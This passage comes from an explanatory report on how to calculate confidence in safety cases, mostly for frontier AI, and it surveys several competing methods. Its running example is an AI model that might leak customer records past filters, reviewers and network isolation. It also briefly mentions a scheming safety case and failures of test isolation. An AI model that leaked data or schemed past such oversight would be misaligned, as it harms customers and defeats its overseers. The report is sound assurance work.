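| Confidence in each claim | Most claims that keep 95%, product | Most claims that keep 95%, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 |
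| 99.9% | 51 | 50 |
| 99.99% | 512 | 500 |

The rules agree so closely because overlaps between small doubts are rare. With n claims that each have a doubt of d, the product is

(1 − d)ⁿ = 1 − nd + [n(n − 1)/2]d² − …

If seven independent claims each have doubt d, the probability that all of them are true is (1 − d)⁷, which expands to 1 − 7d + 21d² − …. The first two terms equal 1 minus the sum of the doubts. When d is 0.7%, the third term is about 0.001, so subtracting the sum of the doubts gives a result within about a tenth of a percentage point of the full product. When d is 10%, the product is 48%, but subtracting the sum of the doubts gives 30%.

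Arranging the claims differently doesn't help. Bloomfield and Rushby show that both rules depend only on the confidences at the bottom of the argument. They imagine a case in which every parent claim rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim, with 99% confidence in everything at the bottom. The product rule gives 96% confidence one level up, 85% at the second level, about half at the third, and below 8% at the fourth, where the top claim depends on 256 items. By then, confidence under the sum of doubts has already reached 0.

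### Floors and ceilings in a case with 20 claims

With this many claims, a limit that seems harmless on a single estimate can determine the result. The table shows a hypothetical case with 20 necessary claims, first with all of them at 99.9%, then with 19 at 99.5% and one at 0.

| Estimates | Limit | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 at 99.9% | None | 98.0% | 98% |
| All 20 at 99.9% | Ceiling of 99% | 81.8% | 80% |
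| All 20 at 99.9% | Ceiling of 95% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 19 at 99.5%, one at 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 19 at 99.5%, one at 0 | Floor of 1% | 0.9% | 0% |

A ceiling of 99% lowers each estimate by less than one percentage point but lowers the product by 16 points, from 98.0% to 81.8%. Whether the lower figure is better depends on why the assessor uses the ceiling. If claims she rates at 99.9% have turned out true only 99% of the time, and her errors are independent, 81.8% is right. If she chose the ceiling because 99% sounded modest, most of the doubt in the product comes from the ceiling.

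Her errors may also have a common cause. Suppose she otherwise trusts her 20 estimates but sees a 1% chance that her whole method of assessing claims is worthless. She should count that doubt once, whereas a ceiling on her confidence in each claim would count it 20 times. Counting it once leaves her at least 0.99 × 98.0%, or 97.0%, confident that all 20 claims are true.

The floor has much less effect here. The 19 good claims have a product of 90.9%, and multiplying by the 1% floor leaves 0.9%. In the earlier example with eleven items of evidence, a floor of 0.01 under the worst likelihood ratio raised the final probability to 99.8%, because the other ten ratios were greater than 1 and outweighed it. A confidence is never greater than 1, so the other claims in a conjunction can't make up for a weak one. This is the right behaviour if the argument needs the weak claim.

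### When only one assessor says zero

Now suppose five assessors judge the twentieth claim. Four give it 99% and the fifth gives it 0. The company pools their answers and multiplies the result by the 90.9% for the other 19 claims. The floors in this table apply only to the fifth assessor's answer.

| Pooling rule for the twentieth claim | No floor | Floor of 0.01 | Floor of 0.0001 | Floor of 0.000001 |
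|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 85% | 78% | 65% |

With a floor of 0.01, the four assessors have odds of 99 and the fifth has odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of these odds is the fifth root of 99⁴ × 1/99, or 15.75, which is a probability of 94.0%. Multiplying this by 90.9% gives 85%.

The same five opinions can therefore produce any total from 0 to 85%. If the fifth assessor had agreed with the others, the total would have been 90%. Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to assigning a four in five chance that the total is 90% and a one in five chance that it is 0, which averages to 72%. But those chances only reflect how many assessors hold each view, so the company should ask the fifth assessor for her evidence before pooling the opinions.

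Pooling each claim separately can also hide the fact that all the assessors think the argument fails. Suppose an argument has five claims, and each of five assessors gives a probability of 0 to a different claim and 99% to the other four. Each assessor's probabilities multiply to 0. Yet the arithmetic mean for each claim is 79.2%, and the product of the five means is 31%. The company should therefore ask each assessor for a probability for the whole argument as well as for each claim.

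### Does a thorough case lose by listing more claims?

Under both rules, adding a necessary claim with any doubt lowers total confidence. Barrett and colleagues object that a more thorough safety case will therefore tend to score lower than a careless one. A developer who needs to reach 95% would have a reason to stop listing assumptions.

The reply is that an assumption carries the same doubt whether or not anyone writes it down. Bloomfield and Rushby write M for whatever is missing from an incomplete step, so that the full logic is

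(W and M and S) implies C.

An assessor who multiplies only her confidence in W and S treats M as certain.

Suppose that the assessor of the company's safety case is 98% confident in each of the three subclaims about the filter, the code reviewer and the internet connection. She is also 99% confident in the sideclaim that emails, code and a direct connection are the only ways out. Multiplying these gives 93.2%. Then a colleague points out that the assistant can send calendar invitations, which could contain customer records. The company adds a subclaim that the invitations don't contain any, and the assessor gives it 95%. If she keeps 99% for the new sideclaim, that these four are the only ways out, the product falls to 88.5%.

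The longer case has a lower total only because the short case left out the doubt about the invitations. The old sideclaim was true only if the invitations were safe and there were no further ways out, so its probability should have been 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, rather than 99%. With that correction, the short case also totals 88.5%.

Adding steps to an argument can also raise confidence if each step is easier to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. For less critical software, developers may argue directly that the code meets the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they have to show that the code meets detailed low-level requirements and that these meet the high-level ones. If an assessor would be 90% confident in the direct argument and 97% confident in each smaller step, the two steps together give about 94%.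 The longer argument would give less confidence than the direct one only if confidence in each step fell below about 94.9%.

These replies assume that assessors adjust their probabilities to the size of each claim, which people may not do. If an assessor never goes above 99%, splitting one claim into ten lowers the highest probability she can give it from 99% to 90.4%, even if the system and the evidence are unchanged. So the penalty on thoroughness is partly real. An analyst can check for it by asking the assessor to estimate the parent claim directly and comparing that estimate with the product of the subclaim probabilities. If the gap is large, the direct estimate may overlook something or the assessor may have overstated her doubts about the subclaims, and the analyst would have to examine the subclaims to find out which.

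Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor to multiply the result by a factor f to reflect a stronger justification. Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and worry that other people couldn't reproduce them. In their own example, raising the 17.4% result to 95% would take a factor of about 5.5, and the final number would then depend more on the adjustment than on the seven estimates.

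*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another approach, a measure by Goodenough and colleagues called a Baconian probability, which records how many of the identified doubts, or defeaters, the developer has resolved. A case with 38 of 40 resolved scores 38|40, which isn't a probability in the usual sense. Confidence increases as developers find and resolve more doubts, but the measure doesn't define by how much, so an assessor can't use it to decide whether 38|40 is better than 3|3. A developer could also improve the count by listing doubts that are easy to dismiss.

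Bloomfield and Rushby ask how modern aircraft can be so safe when calculations like these give little confidence in their safety. One of their answers is that the calculations don't account for how aircraft work. A flight-control computer recalculates its commands many times a second, so it can soon correct a small error, and backup systems often mask a fault in one component. A claim that some software is free of faults can therefore be false without endangering the aircraft. Their other answer is that engineers can justify much less confidence before an aircraft enters service than after years of safe flights. Developers of frontier AI would have to show that their systems tolerate faults in a similar way, and they don't yet have the years of experience.

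## Do all subclaims have to be multiplied together?

Multiplying the subclaims' confidences makes sense if the parent claim depends on every subclaim. But the product can be much too low if the subclaims back each other up or deal with different circumstances. In their December 2025 report (also released as a preprint in March 2026), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product rule and the sum of doubts for general use. They now offer several formulas, and the assessor picks one for each step according to how its subclaims support the parent claim. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the result can range from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula.

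### What was wrong with the old rules

Suppose the company is 90% confident that its email filter catches every customer record. It then pays someone to read each email before it goes out, and is 90% confident that this person catches every record too. A record now gets out only if both checks miss it, so the company should be more confident that no record leaves by email. But under the product rule, adding the second check lowers the total from 90% to 81%.

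Bloomfield and Rushby object that both old rules always produce very low confidence in the top claim of a full-sized case and take little account of the argument's structure. Logically, every subclaim must be true, whatever it contributes, but they now think a probability calculation should reflect why each subclaim is there.

They still think the old rules are useful as warning signs, because a low product can prompt an assessor to look for weak subclaims.

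The new method uses the same outline for every step:

confidence in parent = k × h(c₁, …, cₙ) × confidence in sideclaim.

In this formula, h combines the subclaims, and k is an optional factor for the strength of the inference, normally 1. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate k with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault could activate. If the assessor has 0.8 confidence in a subclaim about test coverage, 0.9 in the sideclaim, and 0.95 in the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code, the confidence in the claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

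### Diverse support

Now suppose that the engineers support the same claim in two ways, by testing the program and by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways in which the parent claim could be false as points in a rectangle. Each subclaim eliminates some of these concerns, and confidence is the share that at least one subclaim eliminates. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply:

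confidence in parent = 1 − d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ.

With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

The formula's accuracy depends on how much the subclaims overlap, especially when each one is weak. For two subclaims at 49%, it gives 74%, but the true figure could be as low as 49% if they eliminate the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they eliminate entirely different ones.

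The formula can also count the assessor's starting opinion twice. Suppose she was already 80% confident that the program had no unreachable code, and that the first method alone would have raised this to 95% and the second alone to 90%. By Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratios are 4.75 and 2.25. Together they raise her odds from 4 to 42.75, or 97.7% confidence, whereas the formula gives 99.5%. The formula comes close to Bayes' theorem here only if she started near even odds.

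Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% for the sideclaim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. This lowers the total from 99.5% to 89.6%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. If the sideclaim is only about independence, the multiplication is too harsh, because the assessor would still have the 95% from testing if the methods overlapped. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying is right for the part of the sideclaim that says the two methods are enough to establish the parent claim.

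### Separate circumstances, overlapping support and chains

Subclaims can also divide up the circumstances in which the system might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is

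0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

The sideclaim is that the three circumstances don't overlap and together cover every case. With 99% confidence in this sideclaim, the total is 89.6%. If every circumstance carries the same risk, the formula becomes a plain average.

The opposite extreme is containment, in which one subclaim eliminates every concern that the others eliminate. The others then add nothing, so confidence in the parent claim equals the highest confidence among the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to build an argument this way, but taking the highest confidence gives a useful lower limit for diverse support when nobody can show that the methods are independent.

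Finally, if each subclaim builds on the one before, as in the cyber-misuse example, the right calculation is still a product of conditional probabilities.

### Seven results for the same three subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the chain, they assume that confidence in the second subclaim rises to 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third rises to 0.95 if the first two are true. The last column here shows the results if confidence in the third is 0 instead.

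| Formula | What it assumes | Result | With the third at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All are needed, with any dependence between them | 0.55 | 0 |
| Product | All are needed and they are independent | 0.612 | 0 |
| Chain | All are needed and each builds on the last | 0.761 | 0 |
| Equal average | They cover separate circumstances of equal risk | 0.85 | 0.583 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate circumstances of unequal risk | 0.86 | 0.62 |
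| Containment | The strongest covers everything the others do | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Diverse support | Each can make up for the others and their doubts are independent | 0.997 | 0.985 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give the weighted average as 0.865, but their sum, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85, equals 0.86. Swapping the last two weights would produce 0.865, and the result when 0.8 is replaced by zero would then be 0.705 instead of 0.62.

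Every result is multiplied by the confidence in the sideclaim. A confidence of 0.9 lowers the sum of doubts result to 0.495 and the diverse support result to 0.897, and a confidence of 0 makes every result 0. So with the new formulas, zero confidence in some subclaims no longer makes the result 0, but zero confidence in any sideclaim still does.

The effect of the zero depends on the subclaim's purpose. In the first three rows, the argument has lost something essential. In the averages, one set of circumstances has no protection and the others are unaffected. An assessor who reports 0.62 should add that the unprotected circumstances account for 30% of the risk, because a reader could easily take 0.62 to mean moderate confidence in all circumstances.

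Under diverse support, the zero means that one method has eliminated no concerns, so the result is the same as if the engineers had never tried it: 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.985. That is sensible if the static analysis crashed before producing any output. But the zero could also have been recorded because the analysis found unreachable code, in which case the parent claim is false and 0.985 is absurd.

### Can confidence exceed that of a necessary subclaim?

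Bloomfield and Rushby require every subclaim to be true when they check the logic, but count the concerns that at least one subclaim eliminates when they calculate confidence. This is the hardest part of their new method to accept, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it departs from the standard reading of probabilistic logic.

The probability that all three subclaims in the table are true can't exceed 0.8, the lowest of their confidences. The last four results are all higher, so they must be probabilities that the parent claim is true, which include cases where it holds even though a subclaim is false. If the three subclaims are independent, at least one is false 38.8% of the time. A total of 99.7% implies that the parent claim is still true in 99.2% of those cases. This is believable for three independent checks of the same code, any one of which would be enough.

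The diverse support formula is wrong for the company's original argument, which needs all three of its subclaims, so its result is not believable there. An average doesn't fit either, even though emails, code and a direct connection are separate routes. Over a year the assistant may use all three, and the top claim is that no record gets out by any of them. With confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the probability that all three routes are safe is at most 80%, while the equally weighted average is 85%. That average is the probability that the company would stop a single attempted leak if each route were equally likely.

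Bloomfield and Rushby defend the method by pointing out that assessors settle soundness before they calculate anything. If an engineer shows that the assistant does have an internet connection, the case goes back for repair, and nobody calculates 0.583 or 0.985.

The same should happen if someone refutes a necessary subclaim after the calculation. The old total no longer applies, and the company has to change the system or find another argument. Suppose the engineers learn that they ran the static analysis on the wrong version of the program. If they can show that testing is sufficient, they could rewrite the step to rely on testing alone, but their confidence would fall from 99.5% to 95%.

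This defence deals well with zeros but less well with middling confidences. Assessors judge soundness without a numerical cut-off, so two of them might both give the third subclaim 0.5, and one might accept it and report 99.3% under diverse support while the other sends the case back and reports no figure. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities help to expose subclaims that are only weakly true, but concede that their formulas don't react much to one weak subclaim among many. To notice it, the assessor has to read the individual confidences or calculate the product as well.

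### When a calculation needs a Bayesian network

These formulas are too simple for some kinds of dependence, which a Bayesian network can represent. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain fact to the facts it directly influences, plus a table of conditional probabilities for each fact. Software can use it to calculate the probability of any fact given the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby use one for the claim that a program is correct because it passed its tests. Engineers write the program from a specification. From the same specification they derive the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is right. An error in the specification can therefore produce both a faulty program and an oracle that doesn't notice the fault. The illustrative inputs are:

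- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
- If it is correct, the program is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If it isn't, these fall to 50% and 2%.
- A correct program always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with a bad one.
- An incorrect program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one.

On these inputs, an incorrect program has a 14.1% chance of passing. An assessor who overlooked the shared specification would use the oracle's average reliability of 94% for both correct and incorrect programs, and would get 6.5%. Her estimate would be less than half the correct figure because the oracle is more likely to be bad when the program is incorrect.

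Confidence in the program rises from 98.5% to 99.8% if it passes the tests and falls only to 68% if it fails, since a bad oracle often rejects good programs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a check, before testing begins, that the specification is testable. With their probabilities for this check, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls to 7.6%, and confidence after a failed test falls to 35%.

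Bloomfield and Rushby report different figures for an incorrect program's chance of passing: 33.07% without the check and 13.33% with it. The 33.07% can't follow from their printed inputs, under which an incorrect program passes at most 30% of the time. Both figures fit a network in which a bad oracle passes an incorrect program about 86% of the time, so the model probably contained a typing error. The check helps with either set of inputs, and they say all the inputs were "plucked from the air" anyway.

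The example also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong formula. In their ordinary argument diagram for the same program, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidences for the test results (97%), the specification (99%) and the oracle (92%), which gives 96%. But the tests are worth little if the oracle is bad, so these aren't three separate circumstances. With no confidence in the oracle, the average would still be 65%.

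Software can't derive a useful network from a safety case, because the argument doesn't record which facts influence each other. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their simple formulas by default and a network for steps with complicated dependencies. They expect that drawing the network will usually show whether a step needs one.

### Arguments with two legs

Littlewood and Wright studied how much confidence a second line of argument adds to a safety claim (*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, 2007). A British defence standard had suggested supporting software claims with both a logical proof and statistical testing, but nobody knew how much extra confidence using both justified.

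In Littlewood and Wright's example, the claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a test in which no failures occurred, and the other is a proof that the program meets its specification. The test depends on the oracle and the proof depends on the specification, but an error in the specification also makes the oracle less trustworthy. They built a network with 12 adjustable parameters to see how an expert's beliefs affect the result, instead of trying only one set of numbers.

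In a reasonably plausible case, the second leg reduced doubt to a third of its previous level, which would turn a 10% doubt into 3.3%. If the second leg also had a 10% doubt and the two legs were independent, the combined doubt would be 1%. Littlewood and Wright warn against assuming independence, which studies of backup software had already found very hard to achieve.

They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable. In an invented example, the tests have left an assessor 90.5% confident that the system is safe. She thinks a proof is much easier to complete if the specification is wrong, because a specification with missing requirements leaves less to prove.

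| Specification | System | Probability before the proof | Chance that the proof succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | 85.5% | 30% | 0.2565 |
| Correct | Unsafe | 4.5% | 10% | 0.0045 |
| Wrong | Safe | 5% | 90% | 0.0450 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 5% | 80% | 0.0400 |

Whether the specification is correct or wrong, the proof is more likely to succeed for a safe system than for an unsafe one. But when the proof succeeds, her confidence drops to (0.2565 + 0.0450)/0.3460, or 87.1%, because the success is also evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs about real systems would have this effect. The formulas for diverse support can't show it, because in all of them a further subclaim either raises confidence or leaves it unchanged.

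Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting a claim with several diverse arguments, or legs, might also help in frontier AI safety cases. It might make it easier to reach 95% overall in their cyber-misuse fragment, where each of the seven components would otherwise need about 99.3%. If each component had two independent legs, each leg would need only about 91.5%. But if the two legs always failed together, each component would have only 91.5% and the product would be about 54%. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on evidence that the legs fail independently.

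### A NASA review of twelve methods

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, reviews 12 methods. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related theories, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results changed sensibly. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. Of the other three papers, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that wasn't suitable for testing.

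One counterexample concerns a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, who divide the assessment of each claim into sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The argument covers 21 hazards with equal weights. For each of the first 20, a formal proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. For the last, two kinds of evidence combine to give 0.815. The average is 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then cut the evidence for one hazard to a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.9, which should alarm anybody who reads it. The new average is

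(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815)/21 = 0.765.

Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument because its uncertainty was high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes the same comparison even though one hazard is almost certainly uncontrolled.

Graydon and Holloway also merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence. They report that sufficiency dropped to 0.079 and that the argument became unacceptable. This seems to be a mistake. The figure is the sum of the three remaining values divided by 21, but the method's formula divides by 3, which gives 0.555. The uncertainty would then be 0.075, so the argument would still be acceptable. A weaker form of their objection still holds, because merging hazards alone shouldn't lower sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.555.

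Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the first counterexample that an assessor would have rejected the badly supported subclaim before calculating anything. They call the second type of example contrived, arguing that if engineers divide one test campaign into ten, each part will justify less confidence than the whole, so the average won't change wildly.

That reply works for evidence but not for hazards, since a proof about one hazard doesn't get weaker when someone lists the hazard separately. A better reply is to weight subclaims by risk. With equal weights, subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. But if the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten replacements should share half the weight, and the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway point out that the published examples always gave hazards equal weights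 and offered no other guidance on choosing weights.

Another counterexample is a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated two hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a sideclaim. If confidence in the two subclaims together is 90%, their method gives 76.5% confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

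In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) explain why such networks stay so confident. The probability of a conclusion includes the cases in which a premise is false and the conclusion is true anyway. Someone has to supply probabilities for those cases but can rarely estimate them reliably. Nešić and colleagues therefore leave those cases out and calculate only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability. They report that this limit behaves as expected on Graydon and Holloway's examples. They also argue that a premise isn't needed if the conclusion can be true without it. Bloomfield and Rushby take nearly the opposite view of diverse support, where most of the extra confidence comes from cases in which one method fails and another succeeds.

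Herd and colleagues are developing a method that separates missing evidence from evidence against a claim. They use Subjective Logic, in which an opinion consists of amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An assessor with no test results and one who had seen the filter fail would both record a belief of 0, but the first would record complete uncertainty and the second would record disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby settle counterevidence before they calculate anything, so they consider theories of this type a poor fit for their approach.

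### Evidence that the methods work

A method that handles a list of known counterexamples may still give inaccurate results. Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on those who propose a method, and found empirical assessments for only two of the 12 methods. In one assessment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from theirs by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as the students' judgements varied when they repeated the task. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, and nobody knew whether the students were right.

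In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation of a method and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway caution that people often give the answers they think researchers want.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and only one favoured quantitative methods. Some doubted that a number could capture a nuanced assessment, or that the calculations were trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler formulas in a supporting role will ease these doubts. They suggest comparing their method with the informal ways engineers already decide how much assurance work a less critical system needs, but have not yet done so.

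## When is a tiny probability of failure believable?

Although multiplying confidences can make a sound safety case look hopeless, multiplying failure probabilities can make a case look stronger than it is. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and harm requires all three to fail together, the product is one in a million. Few developers could run enough tests to check a figure that small. Before believing it, an assessor needs to know how often one cause disables several safeguards and how likely the argument for the figure is to be wrong.

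### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a customer record leaves the company by email only if both a filter and a human reviewer miss it, and each misses 1% of records. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of records. But some records are hard for both to catch. For example, the filter and a hurried reviewer might both miss a customer's details in the corner of a screenshot.

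Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables the other safeguards too, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent, and shared causes account for more than 90% of it.

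| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

A third safeguard cuts the failure probability by a factor of 100 if all failures are independent, but by only 7% if a tenth of them have a shared cause. The combined failure probability cannot fall below βp, however many safeguards the company adds. For three safeguards to keep it near one in a million, no more than about 1 failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause. By the 3/n rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 recorded failures, none with a shared cause.

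The model crudely assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, which is too pessimistic if the third safeguard works quite differently from the others. Estimates of β also have to come from records of past failures, and frontier AI has few. In 2026, several AI developers had failures in the isolation around their tests, and two of those failures involved the same outside evaluator. An assessor who treated each developer's isolation as independent would have missed a shared cause.

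### Doubt about the argument

A calculated probability of disaster also depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument about it is sound. The probability of disaster is then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of disaster, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had concluded that the disaster was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

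It would take a good reason to put the chance of a flaw in a long safety argument far below one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. These comparisons are loose, since some retractions are for misconduct and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

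To estimate the chance more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its background theory, the model of the particular situation, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three hold up:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

History has examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case objected that severe harm may not require stealth.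 This was a doubt about theory, so handling the test results more carefully would not have resolved it.

### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole Earth into more strange matter. One influential paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

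Ord and colleagues conclude that the 0.3% chance of a flawed argument would easily overshadow the risk estimate of 2 in a billion. But the second term of the formula exceeds that estimate only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is more than about 1 in 1.5 million. Someone who found strange matter wildly implausible before reading the paper could reasonably put that chance lower.

The arguments did turn out to have a flaw. They relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays. But observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see the same thing even if most planets had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit.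 So the chance of a flaw shouldn't be read as the chance of disaster.

Even the published limits changed. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), another team of physicists first put the risk below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Their revised paper gave a limit of 1 in 50,000.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk society might accept. If 6.5 billion lives are at stake and the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, but admitted that nobody had much idea of the right value.

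A flawed argument is often a bigger problem in an AI safety case than in one for a particle collider, because the AI has a known way of doing harm. A collider probably wouldn't destroy the Earth even if the physicists had made a mistake, but a leak is quite likely if the company is wrong about its filter, its reader and its network. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of a leak if it is, that possibility alone adds 0.2% to the total probability of a leak.

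### Objections to the argument from doubt

Doubt about an argument should raise an estimated failure probability of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate that is very close to 1. For moderate probabilities, a flaw in the argument could have made the estimate too high as easily as too low, so doubt shouldn't push it in either direction.

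A critic might also say that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This reply is convincing, but it makes the result depend heavily on what assessors believed before they saw any safety argument. Two people who agree about the quality of an argument can still disagree about the total probability of disaster because one found the disaster more plausible to begin with.

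Then there is the possibility that Ord and colleagues are themselves mistaken. They suppose that there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

A tiny probability can be believable even though any argument for it could be flawed, because a second argument may still hold if the first fails. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would quickly decay. If that were wrong, the black holes would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced dangerous ones. If that were wrong too, the continued existence of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes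 that could consume the Earth quickly.

The beta-factor model applies to arguments as well as to safeguards. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If they share a tenth of their flaws, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

### The cautious bound and backup claims

An assessor who can't estimate the chance of failure given a flawed argument can assume the worst and set it to 1. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derive the resulting bound. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x in the claim that a system fails on at most a fraction y of the occasions when someone needs it. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and the system always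 fails with probability x. The probability that it fails next time is therefore at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

With 1% doubt in a claimed rate of 0.00001, the bound is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about 1%. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, so the expert would barely lower the bound by claiming a rate of 0.

Engineers sometimes try to get around this by leaving a margin. They become highly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, then treat it as certain that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Under the bound, this is legitimate only if they are at least 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 claim. Bishop and colleagues call their result "very conservative" and doubt that it is useful in practice without further evidence.

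A backup claim is a more modest claim about the same system that holds even if the ambitious one fails. Suppose the expert is certain that the rate is below 0.001, as well as 99% confident that it is below 0.00001. The worst case for the remaining 1% is now a rate of 0.001 instead of constant failure:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002.

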